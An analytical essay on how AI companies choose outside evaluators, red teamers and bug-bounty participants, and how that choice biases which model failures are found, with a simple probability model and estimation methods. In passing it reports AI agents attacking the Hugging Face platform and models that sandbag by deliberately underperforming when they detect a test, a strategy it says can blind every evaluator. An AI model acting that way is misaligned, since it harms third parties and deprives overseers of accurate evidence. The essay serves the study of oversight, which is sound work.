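# How the choice of outside evaluators biases which AI failures get found

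## Who the outside evaluators are and how they are chosen

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model, or reviews its developer's safety practices, without working for the developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tests before they release a model and also ask outsiders to evaluate it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outsiders can confirm that the company's tests are sound, apply methods the company has not tried, and bring knowledge it lacks. Developers publish some of the outsiders' findings in the system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards.

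The developer usually picks the outside evaluators and has a large say in what they examine and what they may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of any assessment that draws on non-public information, typically under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which OpenAI has since brought in as evaluators, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from evaluators themselves.

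Known AI failures are therefore a selection from the failures that exist, and the developer does much of the selecting, even when everyone is honest. A company that hires excellent virologists as evaluators will learn a lot about how its model handles virology, but may miss failures in other fields.

### How outsiders get to test a model

Most outside testing is uninvited. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. These evaluators choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's approval, but they see only the finished product. They can seldom tell what conditions the company ran its own tests under, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

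A bug bounty programme pays people for reporting flaws. It may be open to all or by invitation only, but the company decides which flaws it will pay for.

The other routes are open only to invited evaluators, meaning outside evaluators whom the developer has chosen or admitted. Some are individual experts on contract. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios they had devised on a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores when deciding how to release ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

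Specialist evaluation organisations take on larger jobs and use their own methods. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers for its o3 model in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects companies' answers to a safety questionnaire. Part of this work is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses.

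OpenAI's list for o3 also included the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards.

The newest route is embedding, in which an evaluator works inside a company with some of the access its employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the final version could not have caught this because the trouble arose much earlier in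 development. Apollo Research markets itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

Some invited evaluators do not test anything. Buck, of the safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes producing new facts about a model from analysing evidence someone else produced, and finds it odd that papers on AI auditing so often conflate the two. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claims about models acting against their developer's intentions, using only the company's internal report. OpenAI likewise asked outsiders to review its methods for estimating the worst uses of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, but did not ask them to repeat the experiments. It explained that few organisations outside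 the major labs have the infrastructure to run them. The reviewers' comments changed the procedure. But a reviewer who works from documents can only catch bad reasoning or point out a missing test, and cannot observe a failure that the company's own tests never triggered.

### The evaluators chosen in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which cites the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam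 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise on 12 September. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Over the next two months the companies named their choices.

| Company | Evaluator | What the evaluator does | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Consulting firm; Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads the work | 18 September |
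| Anthropic | METR | Nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do and what risks they pose | 15 October |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Biosecurity organisation; makes a test of models' skill in virology | 15 October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Studies whether models scheme, that is, work covertly against their developers' intentions | 16 November |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models | 16 November |
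| OpenAI | METR | As above | 16 November |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour and builds open tools for doing so | 16 November |

The dates are those of Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The seven places went to six organisations because METR is on both lists.

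Several of the evaluators had worked with the companies before. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year and had tested OpenAI's models since at least o3. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites several earlier joint studies with the company. One reason for these repeat choices is that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Another is that a company sharing secrets will prefer people it has dealt with before. Anthropic's published criteria include expertise in how evaluations of advanced models go wrong, and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. An organisation that has spent years testing such models will meet the expertise requirement more easily than a newcomer. Anthropic is in early talks with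 other candidates, including Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's attack.

Goodfire fits the label of outside evaluator least well. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The arrangement looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz.

He still calls the four organisations good picks, but he objects to the terms, which he says fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the terms. She told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic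 had also said in September that no such standards existed.

Gyges makes a more basic objection about METR and Anthropic, which is that the company can revoke any authority the evaluator has. He was writing a month before Anthropic published any terms, and his claim that the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight goes well beyond his evidence. But he has a point about authority, and it applies to OpenAI too. Neither company had to embed anyone, so each could decide whom to let in and on what conditions.

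### One evaluation from start to finish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest view of who decides what. It sets out the terms of a six-week project due to begin in early December 2026.

OpenAI first chose Transluce as the evaluator. It also reviews and approves the individual Transluce employees who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

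The two sides then negotiated a scope. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Eight weeks before naming any assessor, OpenAI had already published the four areas it wanted outsiders to assess, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI decides what Transluce can access. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem) and records of earlier training and test runs. It can ask for more during the work, and OpenAI can approve or refuse. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions.

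Transluce is largely responsible for the testing and may run some of its own tools and evaluations on the models it has. The evaluator's judgement has the most influence at this step, but only within limits set by the earlier steps.

OpenAI receives the draft before publication and may request redactions of non-public information. A complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee. The agreement names no arbiter outside OpenAI and its foundation.

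Transluce has editorial control of the public report, except that it may not publish results about internal-only models. The report will therefore be in Transluce's own words, but five earlier decisions, most of them made by OpenAI, limit what it can cover.

Other evaluations follow the same order but differ in the details. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies provided internal models and non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved what METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. In the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic held nearly all the formal power. It could veto the whole text, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's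 Risk Report* (2026), two weeks later, Anthropic could still redact text, but METR could tell readers that it had done so.

### Three ways a failure stays unknown

A serious flaw in a model may be missing from public documents because nobody looked for it. The flaw may lie in a subject on which no evaluator had instructions or expertise, or it may appear at a stage of development that outsiders never saw. The Hugging Face incident, for example, happened at a stage that tests of finished models don't cover.

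Evaluators can also test for a failure and miss it. Some models "sandbag", meaning they notice that they are being tested and deliberately underperform. OpenAI says that reading a model's chain of thought has allowed assessors to spot cases that might not have shown up otherwise. An evaluator without that access could run the right test and be falsely reassured. More ordinary causes are also common. The Frontier Model Forum mentions scoring methods with unrecognised biases, and models whose answers shift with small changes in the wording of a question.

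An evaluator may also find a flaw but be unable to publish it. If Transluce finds a flaw that appears only in an internal OpenAI model, Transluce will tell OpenAI but not the public. In a milder case, the evaluator reports a flaw to the company, the company fixes it, and neither has any particular reason to announce it.

When a system card doesn't mention a flaw, readers can't tell whether evaluators never looked for it, looked and missed it, or found it but were barred by contract from publishing it. Each cause needs a different remedy. If nobody looked, the evaluation needs a wider scope or evaluators with other interests. If evaluators missed the flaw, they need better methods or deeper access. If a contract is the obstacle, better tests will only produce more unpublished findings.

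### Biased selection and mistaken results

More testing of the same kind can make a result more accurate, but it doesn't correct a skewed choice of evaluators. If an evaluator tries 200 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and 30 succeed, the measured success rate is 15%, but the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 20%. With 2,000 prompts, the range narrows to roughly 13% to 17%. A second team repeating the work might also find a scoring mistake that the first team made.

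Jailbreak tests don't show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a delusional user. If all the outside evaluators who examine a given model or company work on jailbreaks, the published record can be accurate and still badly mislead readers about where the model fails. The two government institutes' joint test of Claude covered four domains, and even perfect measurement in all four would not have shown how the model performs in a fifth.

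The standard checks on evaluations mostly address errors. The Frontier Model Forum describes replication as re-running tests that the developer has already run, with assessors concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the second team repeats tests that the first team chose. A review of methods can do somewhat better because reviewers may ask which kinds of test are missing, but the kinds they think of depend on who they are.

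## Why similar evaluators miss the same failures: a simple model

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a skewed choice of evaluators can cost, and when it costs nothing. Suppose an AI model has a fixed set of failures and several people search for them separately. They may be outside evaluators or the company's own staff, so call them all testers. Let p(i,j) be the probability that tester i finds failure j. The tester then misses it with probability 1 − p(i,j). If the searches are independent, the probability that nobody finds failure j is the product of these terms over the whole pool:

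P(failure j stays unfound) = (1 − p(1,j)) × (1 − p(2,j)) × … × (1 − p(n,j))

For example, if three testers each have a 30% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the pool has about a 66% chance of finding it. Adding up the pool's chances of finding each failure gives the number of failures it finds on average.

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) used a cruder version of this model for flaws in user interfaces. It assumed that every tester has the same average probability, λ, of finding any given problem, so i testers find N(1 − (1 − λ)^i) of N problems. This curve closely fitted data from 11 studies, with λ averaging about 0.3. The model helps a manager decide how many testers to hire, but not which ones, because it treats them as interchangeable.

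### Five alike, or three and two

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI model has 100 failures, of which 60 are type A (such as jailbreaks) and 40 are type B (such as harmful replies to people in a mental health crisis). An A-specialist finds each type A failure with probability 0.3 and each type B failure with probability 0.02. These probabilities are reversed for a B-specialist.

Five A-specialists all miss a given type A failure with probability 0.7^5, or 0.168, so they find 83% of the 60. They all miss a given type B failure with probability 0.98^5, or 0.904, so they find under 10% of the 40. Here are the averages for every mix that includes at least two A-specialists, and for five B-specialists (illustrative figures, rounded):

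| Pool of five | Type A found, of 60 | Type B found, of 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A-specialists | 49.9 | 3.8 | 53.8 |
| 4 A-specialists, 1 B-specialist | 45.9 | 14.2 | 60.1 |
| 3 A-specialists, 2 B-specialists | 40.2 | 21.6 | 61.8 |
| 2 A-specialists, 3 B-specialists | 32.3 | 26.8 | 59.2 |
| 5 B-specialists | 5.8 | 33.3 | 39.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first swap. Replacing one A-specialist with a B-specialist raises the number of failures found by about six, and replacing a second raises it by less than two.

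A company that judged candidates one at a time would hire five A-specialists. Working alone, an A-specialist finds 18.8 failures on average and a B-specialist finds 13.2, because there are more type A failures to find. But the all-A pool finds eight fewer failures than the best mix.

The company would also overestimate how many failures its five hires would find. Each finds 18.8% of the failures, and putting λ = 0.188 into Nielsen and Landauer's formula predicts that five will find about 65, but they find 54. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that repeating one method always does worse than its average success rate predicts, unless every fault is equally hard to find. If one A-specialist misses a failure, it is probably a hard one for A-specialists, so the next will probably miss it too. This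 happens even if the testers never speak to each other and every search is independent in the sense the product formula requires.

A shared blind spot is a set of failures for which p(i,j) is below some small number ε for every tester i in the pool. A pool of n testers finds any one of these failures with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is roughly nε while nε is small. Type B is a shared blind spot for the A-specialists, with ε just above 0.02. A company would need 35 A-specialists to have an even chance of finding a particular type B failure, whereas two B-specialists would be enough. If the probability is exactly zero, because the contract rules the subject out or nobody has thought of it, hiring more of the same people doesn't improve the chance of finding the failure.

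### What a clean result is worth

With the same numbers, a report of "nothing found" may be only weak evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI model has one particular type B failure. If five A-specialists look and find nothing, the reader should lower that probability only to about 47%, because they would have missed the failure 90% of the time even if it existed. If five B-specialists find nothing, the reader should lower it to about 14%.

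Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result is worth something only if the method succeeds much more often on an unsafe model than on a safe one. In one of her illustrations, a red-teaming campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One such campaign that gets no harmful output is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed set of prompts, where the unsafe model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. Readers learn little from the number of tests, the figure companies can most easily advertise, unless they also know how well those tests bring out the failure in question.

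### When the mixed pool loses

A mixed pool of testers doesn't always find more failures. If the illustrative model instead has 95 failures of type A and 5 of type B, five A-specialists find about 79.5 failures, while three A-specialists and two B-specialists find about 66.4. The mixed pool finds about two more failures of type B but about 15 fewer of type A. With these testers, the mix of three and two finds more failures overall only if type B makes up more than about 27% of all failures.

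That comparison counts every failure equally. If failures are weighted by harm, the mixed pool can be better even at 95 to 5, but only if a type B failure is at least about seven times as harmful as a type A failure. That is plausible if type A is a rude joke and type B is help with a weapon.

Hiring evaluators who differ from the current ones helps only if they are good enough at finding the failures the others miss. In the original example, with 60 type A failures and 40 type B failures, suppose B-specialists found each type B failure with probability 0.15 instead of 0.3. The mixed pool would then find about 53.0 failures, slightly fewer than the five A-specialists would.

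The size of the pool also matters. With the original 60 type A and 40 type B failures, two A-specialists find 32.2 failures, while one specialist of each type finds 31.4. With three or more testers, the best mix finds more than A-specialists alone, because fewer type A failures are left for each additional A-specialist to find.

Littlewood and colleagues show that if two testers of one type are as good as two of the other, one of each is better than either pair, unless each failure is equally hard for both types to find. For a given failure, let a and b be the probabilities that an A-specialist and a B-specialist miss it. The mixed pair misses it with probability ab, and the uniform pairs miss it with probabilities a² and b². Since (a − b)² is never negative, ab is at most the average of a² and b². Averaged over all failures, the mixed pair's miss rate is therefore no higher than the midpoint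 between those of the two uniform pairs. If one uniform pair is much better than the other, the mixed pair may land between them, as in the example with two testers.

Littlewood and colleagues applied their model to an experiment in which computer science students looked for planted faults in railway-signalling programs. Some students read the code and others ran tests. For one program, the estimated share of faults missed was 25.3% for two code readers, 32.9% for two people running tests, and 17.9% for one of each. One fault was missed by 94% of the students running tests but only 15% of the readers, so gaps as wide as the invented one between 0.3 and 0.02 are possible. But when the researchers assumed a different mix of faults, two people running tests did slightly better than the mixed pair. The experiment involved students looking for 16 planted faults, so it shows that such patterns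 can occur but not how common they are among people testing AI models.

### Adding the company's own staff

The company has usually tested the model before outside evaluators do. Suppose its staff are equivalent to ten A-specialists looking for the original 60 type A and 40 type B failures. They find about 58 of type A and 7 of type B. About 34 failures remain, and nearly 33 of them are type B.

Now the company invites one outsider. Another A-specialist finds about 1.2 new failures on average, and a B-specialist finds about 9.8.

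Accounting for in-house staff also changes the result for the model with 95 type A failures and 5 of type B, where the uniform pool of outsiders won easily. After ten in-house A-specialists have tested it, another A-specialist finds about 0.9 new failures and a B-specialist finds about 1.3. The prevalence of type A failures is therefore a good reason to hire A-specialists only for the first few testers. After that, an outsider's usefulness depends on the mix of failures that remain, which nobody can observe directly. A company that judges applicants by how well they do what its own staff do will tend to pick the one who finds fewer new failures.

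### Estimating the total from overlap

Two established methods try to estimate what remains from the pattern of what testers have found. Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where it serves to count animals. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used it since 1992. If one tester finds n1 failures, another finds n2, and some appear on both lists, then

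estimated total = n1 × n2 / overlap

Suppose the first tester finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, including 5, or a quarter, of the first tester's 20. If those 20 are representative of all failures, the second tester found about a quarter of all failures, so the total is about 60.

In the illustrative model with 60 type A failures and 40 type B failures, two A-specialists find 18.8 failures each and have 5.4 in common. The formula gives a total of about 65 instead of 100, because the estimate roughly covers the type A failures and leaves out type B. Close agreement between two evaluators can therefore give false reassurance that they have found nearly everything. These two would agree about as much if there were 400 type B failures, because neither finds more than a few of them.

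With one A-specialist and one B-specialist, the error goes the other way. They find 18.8 and 13.2 failures on average, with an average overlap of 0.6, and the formula gives about 414. The method would do worse in practice, because a real overlap is a whole number. More than half the time, these two testers would have no failures in common, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

These errors are well known in other fields. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a comparison of Norwegian registers of deaths at work, explains that positive dependence between two sources makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high. It also cites earlier work showing that nobody can directly test the method's two assumptions: that the sources are independent and that every case is equally likely to turn up. In *An Experimental Evaluation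 of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that the assumptions don't fully hold in software development and that estimates of the remaining faults are too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

An AI company has few evaluators on any one question, and they often come from similar backgrounds, so its estimates would probably be too low as well. If it gives each evaluator a separate subject, it has no overlap to measure and can't make an estimate.

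### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the other method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It doesn't try to count the remaining failures. It estimates the probability that the next report will describe a failure nobody has reported before:

chance that the next report is new = failures reported exactly once / total number of reports

This is because, if we remove one report at random, the remaining reports miss its failure only when no other report described it, and the fraction above is the share of such reports. Nielsen and Landauer's data include an office software package that 15 people tried out. They ran into 145 problems, 76 of which only one person encountered. Each person encountered about 16% of the 145 on average, for a total of roughly 350 encounters, so about one in five further encounters would have been with a new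 problem. Nielsen and Landauer also thought that this package had more problems to find.

The ten in-house A-specialists file about 188 reports, and about 14 failures appear only once, so the formula estimates that 7% of the next tester's reports would be new. That is a good estimate if the next tester is another A-specialist, since the true figure is about 6%. If the next tester is a B-specialist, the true figure is about 75%.

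So the estimate covers only what testers like the current ones could find. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of automatically generated inputs. He specifies that rare discoveries provide information about what remains undiscovered "within the fuzzer's search space". An evaluator pool also has a search space, made up of the subjects its members know and the instructions they work under. A low Good-Turing figure may mean that the AI model has few failures left, or only that this pool has found most of what it can.

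Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using ordinary users instead. If each report records a real user meeting a defect, their formula estimates how many future users will meet an unknown one. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they describe it as a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports was at or above the true figure in only 53% of trials. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can reliably learn the probability of unseen things without assuming something about how common and rare things are distributed.

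Good-Turing and capture-recapture can also be hard to apply in practice, because both depend on knowing how many times each failure was found. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public bug archives usually contain one entry per bug, however many people encountered it. A system card that lists each failure once, without stating how many evaluators found it, has the same problem.

### When the assumptions fail

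The product formula assumes that testers search independently, but often they don't, and AI tools are making this worse. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. That is one developer's rough impression, and some of the duplicates may be easy bugs that anyone would find. Still, several organisations that all use the same AI agent to test a model may find fewer distinct failures than the same number of independent testers would.

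In the extreme case, where a shared tool makes five A-specialists find exactly the same failures, they would find 18.8 between them instead of 53.8. Because any two of their lists would match, capture-recapture would estimate a total of 18.8, as if no failures remained to be found. Testers who divide the search among themselves overlap less than independent testers and find more between them, which raises the capture-recapture estimate.

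The formula also treats each p(i,j) as fixed, when in practice it depends on time, access and instructions. Suppose the company asks its five A-specialists to look at type B as well, and this raises each specialist's chance of finding a given type B failure from 0.02 to 0.1 without hurting their other work. Together they would find about 66 failures, more than the 62 found by the best mix in the table. Changing what evaluators are asked to do can therefore help as much as changing the evaluators, at least when they are capable of the new task.

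An AI model that sandbags lowers p(i,j) for A-specialists and B-specialists alike, so even a varied pool of evaluators has a shared blind spot. Kaur notes that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects signs of a test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal. Adding more evaluators would then do little good unless they had a way around the strategy, such as access to the model's internal workings.

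Finally, every total above counts minor and catastrophic failures equally. We can fix this by multiplying each failure's chance of discovery by the harm it would do, then comparing the pools' sums. These harm weights are judgements, and for rare disasters they are mostly guesswork, but they can decide which pool is better, as the factor of seven in the example with 95 and 5 shows. A company and a patients' group could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about whom to invite, because they weight jailbreaks and bad advice to people in crisis differently.

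## Vetting, invitations and bug bounties: who is let in

A company looking for outside evaluators tends to start with people it already knows about. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 by contacting researchers and industry professionals, and more than 50 took part, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023.

Later in 2023, OpenAI recruited more openly, inviting experts from around the world to apply to a Red Teaming Network (OpenAI, 2023). It named 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, anthropology and steganography (hiding messages inside other data). Applicants didn't need experience with AI. OpenAI wanted people from many countries, speakers of more than one language, and members of underrepresented groups. It also wanted people who were "passionate about improving AI safety", which selects for outlook more than skill.

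Applications to the network closed on 1 December 2023. Joining didn't guarantee any testing, though, and some members could expect as little as five hours' work in a year. OpenAI picked members for each project according to fit, but it promised to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. Although the network spans 26 fields, OpenAI can still choose a team of only chemists and hackers to test a given model, so its choice of testers matters more than the breadth of the membership.

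OpenAI went back to people it knew for its biology bounties, which pay for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both describe inviting a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" while also reviewing new applications. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme with rolling applications, and past applicants don't have to apply again.

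Anthropic has chosen participants in much the same way. For the bounty described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), it started with researchers from the previous year's programme, then took applications from experienced red teamers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. When the bounty ended in May 2025, the participants moved straight into the next one. Newcomers could apply both times, but they had to pass a selection process that existing participants could skip.

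Sometimes a company picks a partner itself. In November 2026 OpenAI named the security firm Cathedral as a partner for its next "security sprint", in which Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised designated government partners more early access to its future models.

### How OpenAI puts a team together

The fullest description of how outside testers are selected comes from four OpenAI employees. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that the company first decides which subjects to test and which threats to consider, then chooses people to match, decides which version of the model they will get, and writes their instructions.

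Ahmad and colleagues say the ideal mix of people may vary by professional background, education, gender, age, location and language. The right mix depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, hacking, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it cared more about misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. Ahmad and colleagues give no quotas or minimums, so an outsider can't check whether a given team met the ideal.

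The order of the steps matters more than the list of traits. OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about which subjects to test, with good reason, because they have seen the early test results and know what the model should be able to do. But if they leave out a subject, they also don't recruit the people most likely to notice that it is missing.

Ahmad and colleagues reply in part that outsiders help to broaden the list once they arrive, and that OpenAI often lets exploratory testers choose what to test. They report that testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it would sometimes imitate the user's own voice without being asked. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encrypt and decrypt text in certain codes, which led OpenAI to build further evaluations of that ability. So a team can find things its recruiters hadn't planned to look for. But both are discoveries that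 technically minded people would make while playing with a new model, so they don't show how often such a team would notice a failure that a teacher or a nurse would recognise.

The pool of testers may also narrow as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers need more knowledge to judge whether an advanced model's answer is dangerous. An undergraduate chemist could have caught many of a model's errors in 2022, but a tester today may need to be a working specialist. A company that responds by hiring only specialists will get better judgements in the fields it has chosen, but fewer testers from outside them.

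### What applicants must show and sign

The application forms are short. For the biology bounty, OpenAI asks for a name, an affiliation and experience. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account, which rules out people in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer the service. Those accepted must sign an NDA. In the GPT-5.5 round it covered all prompts, model replies, findings and communications, so a doctoral student who needs publications might reasonably decline.

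OpenAI did not disclose in its July notice how it weighs applicants' answers, how many people apply or how many it rejects. Anthropic left out the same information in its 2025 notice. Outsiders can therefore tell whom the stated conditions would exclude, but not whom the programmes actually turn away.

The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bug bounty exclude anyone on a sanctions list and anyone living in a country that the United States has sanctioned. Read literally, the second condition could cover many more countries than the few under a full embargo. Anyone else can take part, but the programme pays only for flaws in code and infrastructure.

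Track record is the requirement most likely to reinforce itself, because testers who get early access gain experience they can cite in their next application. Ahmad and colleagues raise a related concern about fairness. They worry about "picking early winners", where testers gain an advantage in research or business by seeing new models before their rivals do.

Several mild preferences can add up to a strong one. Suppose 100 computer security researchers and 100 social workers would each like to test a model, and there are four hurdles: hearing about the programme, having a suitable record, meeting the account and residence rules, and accepting the NDA. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a security researcher has a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle and a social worker has a 60% chance. About 66 of the researchers get in (0.9^4), but only 13 of the social workers (0.6^4), so a ratio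 of 1.5 to 1 at each hurdle becomes about 5 to 1 overall. The effect is weaker if the same people tend to fail several hurdles. For example, if the same 40 social workers fail all four, the other 60 get in.

Companies also vet people for access to the strongest tools. When Anthropic re-released its Claude Fable 5 model in summer 2026, it set the model's classifiers (AI systems that screen requests) to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work. It expected to keep blocking these uses until it could limit them to "known good actors". In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). AI now finds many security bugs, so an evaluator whom a company hasn't approved may lack both an invitation and the best tools for finding them.

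### What OpenAI wrote about its testers in 2023

OpenAI chose the people who tested GPT-4 for their earlier research or experience in the risk areas it wanted to examine, such as fairness, disinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. The GPT-4 system card acknowledges that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain.

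OpenAI said its choice of testers likely affected how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour. It said the choice also probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

The selection was partly circular. OpenAI chose its risk areas from problems already observed in AI systems and fields where users were showing more interest, then looked for people with a record in those areas. An expert on a problem that AI researchers hadn't yet noticed would have been hard to find this way.

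This admission concerns a team that finished its work in early 2023 and doesn't describe OpenAI's current testers. OpenAI offered no evidence for it, such as a comparison with a different team. It is the informed opinion of people who saw the process and had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

A year later OpenAI's team looked more international. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. That is an improvement, at least for a model that talks. But these counts don't measure the other bias OpenAI had described, towards academics and people in the industry. Two machine learning researchers, one from Nairobi and one from Toronto, would add two countries to the total but might still worry about the same risks.

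### Who takes part in bug bounties

Bug bounties look like the natural corrective, since many of them are open to anyone with a computer. The people who take part in security bounties are nevertheless an unusual group. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026) comes from a company that runs bounties for others, and these are some of its figures:

| Characteristic | Share of hackers |
|---|---|
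| Men | 94% |
| Women | 5% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 88% |
| Highest education: high school | 28% |
| Highest education: college | 53% |
| Highest education: graduate school | 16% |
| Hack part time | 66% |

HackerOne, Bugcrowd's main rival, found a similarly young group in *The 2021 Hacker Report*, with 55% under 25 and 82% hacking part time.

For the 2026 report, Bugcrowd surveyed and interviewed more than 2,000 people whom it calls leading hackers. The sample wasn't random, because people chose to sign up with bounty platforms and then to answer questions about it, and someone who gave up hacking after a month was unlikely to do either. The true share of women may therefore fall outside the range of 4% to 6% that would very probably contain it if the sample were random. Bugcrowd also sells access to these hackers, so it has an interest in how they come across. The report isn't very carefully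 edited, either. An infographic gives 79% as the share who speak two or more languages, while the detailed chart gives 79% for two or three languages and another 15% for more than three.

Still, only an enormous sampling error could hide an even balance of men and women. The bounty hunters are more varied in education than OpenAI's experts of 2022, because more than a quarter of them stopped at high school. Someone without a degree can earn a reputation by finding bugs, which few other routes into outside testing allow.

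None of this describes the people who test AI models for bounties, though they may be similar, since the programmes often run on the same platforms. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) found that 19% of the researchers it surveyed focused on AI systems, up from 9% a year earlier. Valid reports about AI rose by 210% in the year to June 2025. About 65% of the increase concerned security, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read), and 35% concerned safety, such as unethical uses. These figures show that security hackers are moving into AI, but they don't include the hackers' age, gender or profession.

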